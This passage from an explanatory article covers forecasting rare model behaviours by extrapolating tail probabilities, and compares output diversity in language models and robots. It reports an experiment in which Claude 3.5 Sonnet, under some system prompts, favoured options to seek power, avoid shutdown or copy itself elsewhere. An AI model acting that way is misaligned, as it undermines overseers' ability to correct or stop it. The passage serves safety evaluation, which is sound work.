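2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are among the prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 in 100 have a *p* of at least 0.005%, and the single worst has a *p* of 0.7%. The line then predicts a *p* of about 8% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 29% for the worst in 100,000.

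In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model's role). The model answered two-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Using results from 100 to 1,000 system prompts, they forecast the highest probability of that option among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When no system prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors rose to 14 points for their method and 18 for the simpler one.

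They also forecast how many system prompts would make the model prefer the bad option when none of the tested prompts had. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, which could still mean expecting 100 cases and getting 1,100. The simpler method was typically wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones. Real users may ask things unlike any of the test prompts. Answers to two-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can write freely.

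### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A robot gets different results from steering left and steering right, but two different texts from a language model may give the same answer. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that training raised a measure of variety in wording from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different texts would have suggested that the model had gained alternatives.

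This also limits an advantage that language models have over diffusion and flow policies. The probability of a particular text is easy to compute, because it is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But a behaviour such as giving dangerous advice can be worded in too many ways for anyone to sum their probabilities. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a specific sentence or a two-choice answer directly, but had to sample repeatedly to estimate the probability of a general behaviour.

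A person or program can often check a language model's text before it has any effect. The model can write 16 solutions to a problem and discard 15, whereas a vehicle that samples one bad steering command may crash. Alternatives are therefore more useful to a language model than to a robot that cannot retry, provided the answers differ. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points for the original model but only 0.4 for Think, whose answers were nearly all alike and already 93% correct. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, the same method made every model less accurate, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception.

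The advantage disappears when nobody checks the text before it takes effect. A model that sends messages or deletes files by writing commands is in much the same position as the robot, because it may not be able to undo a bad sample.
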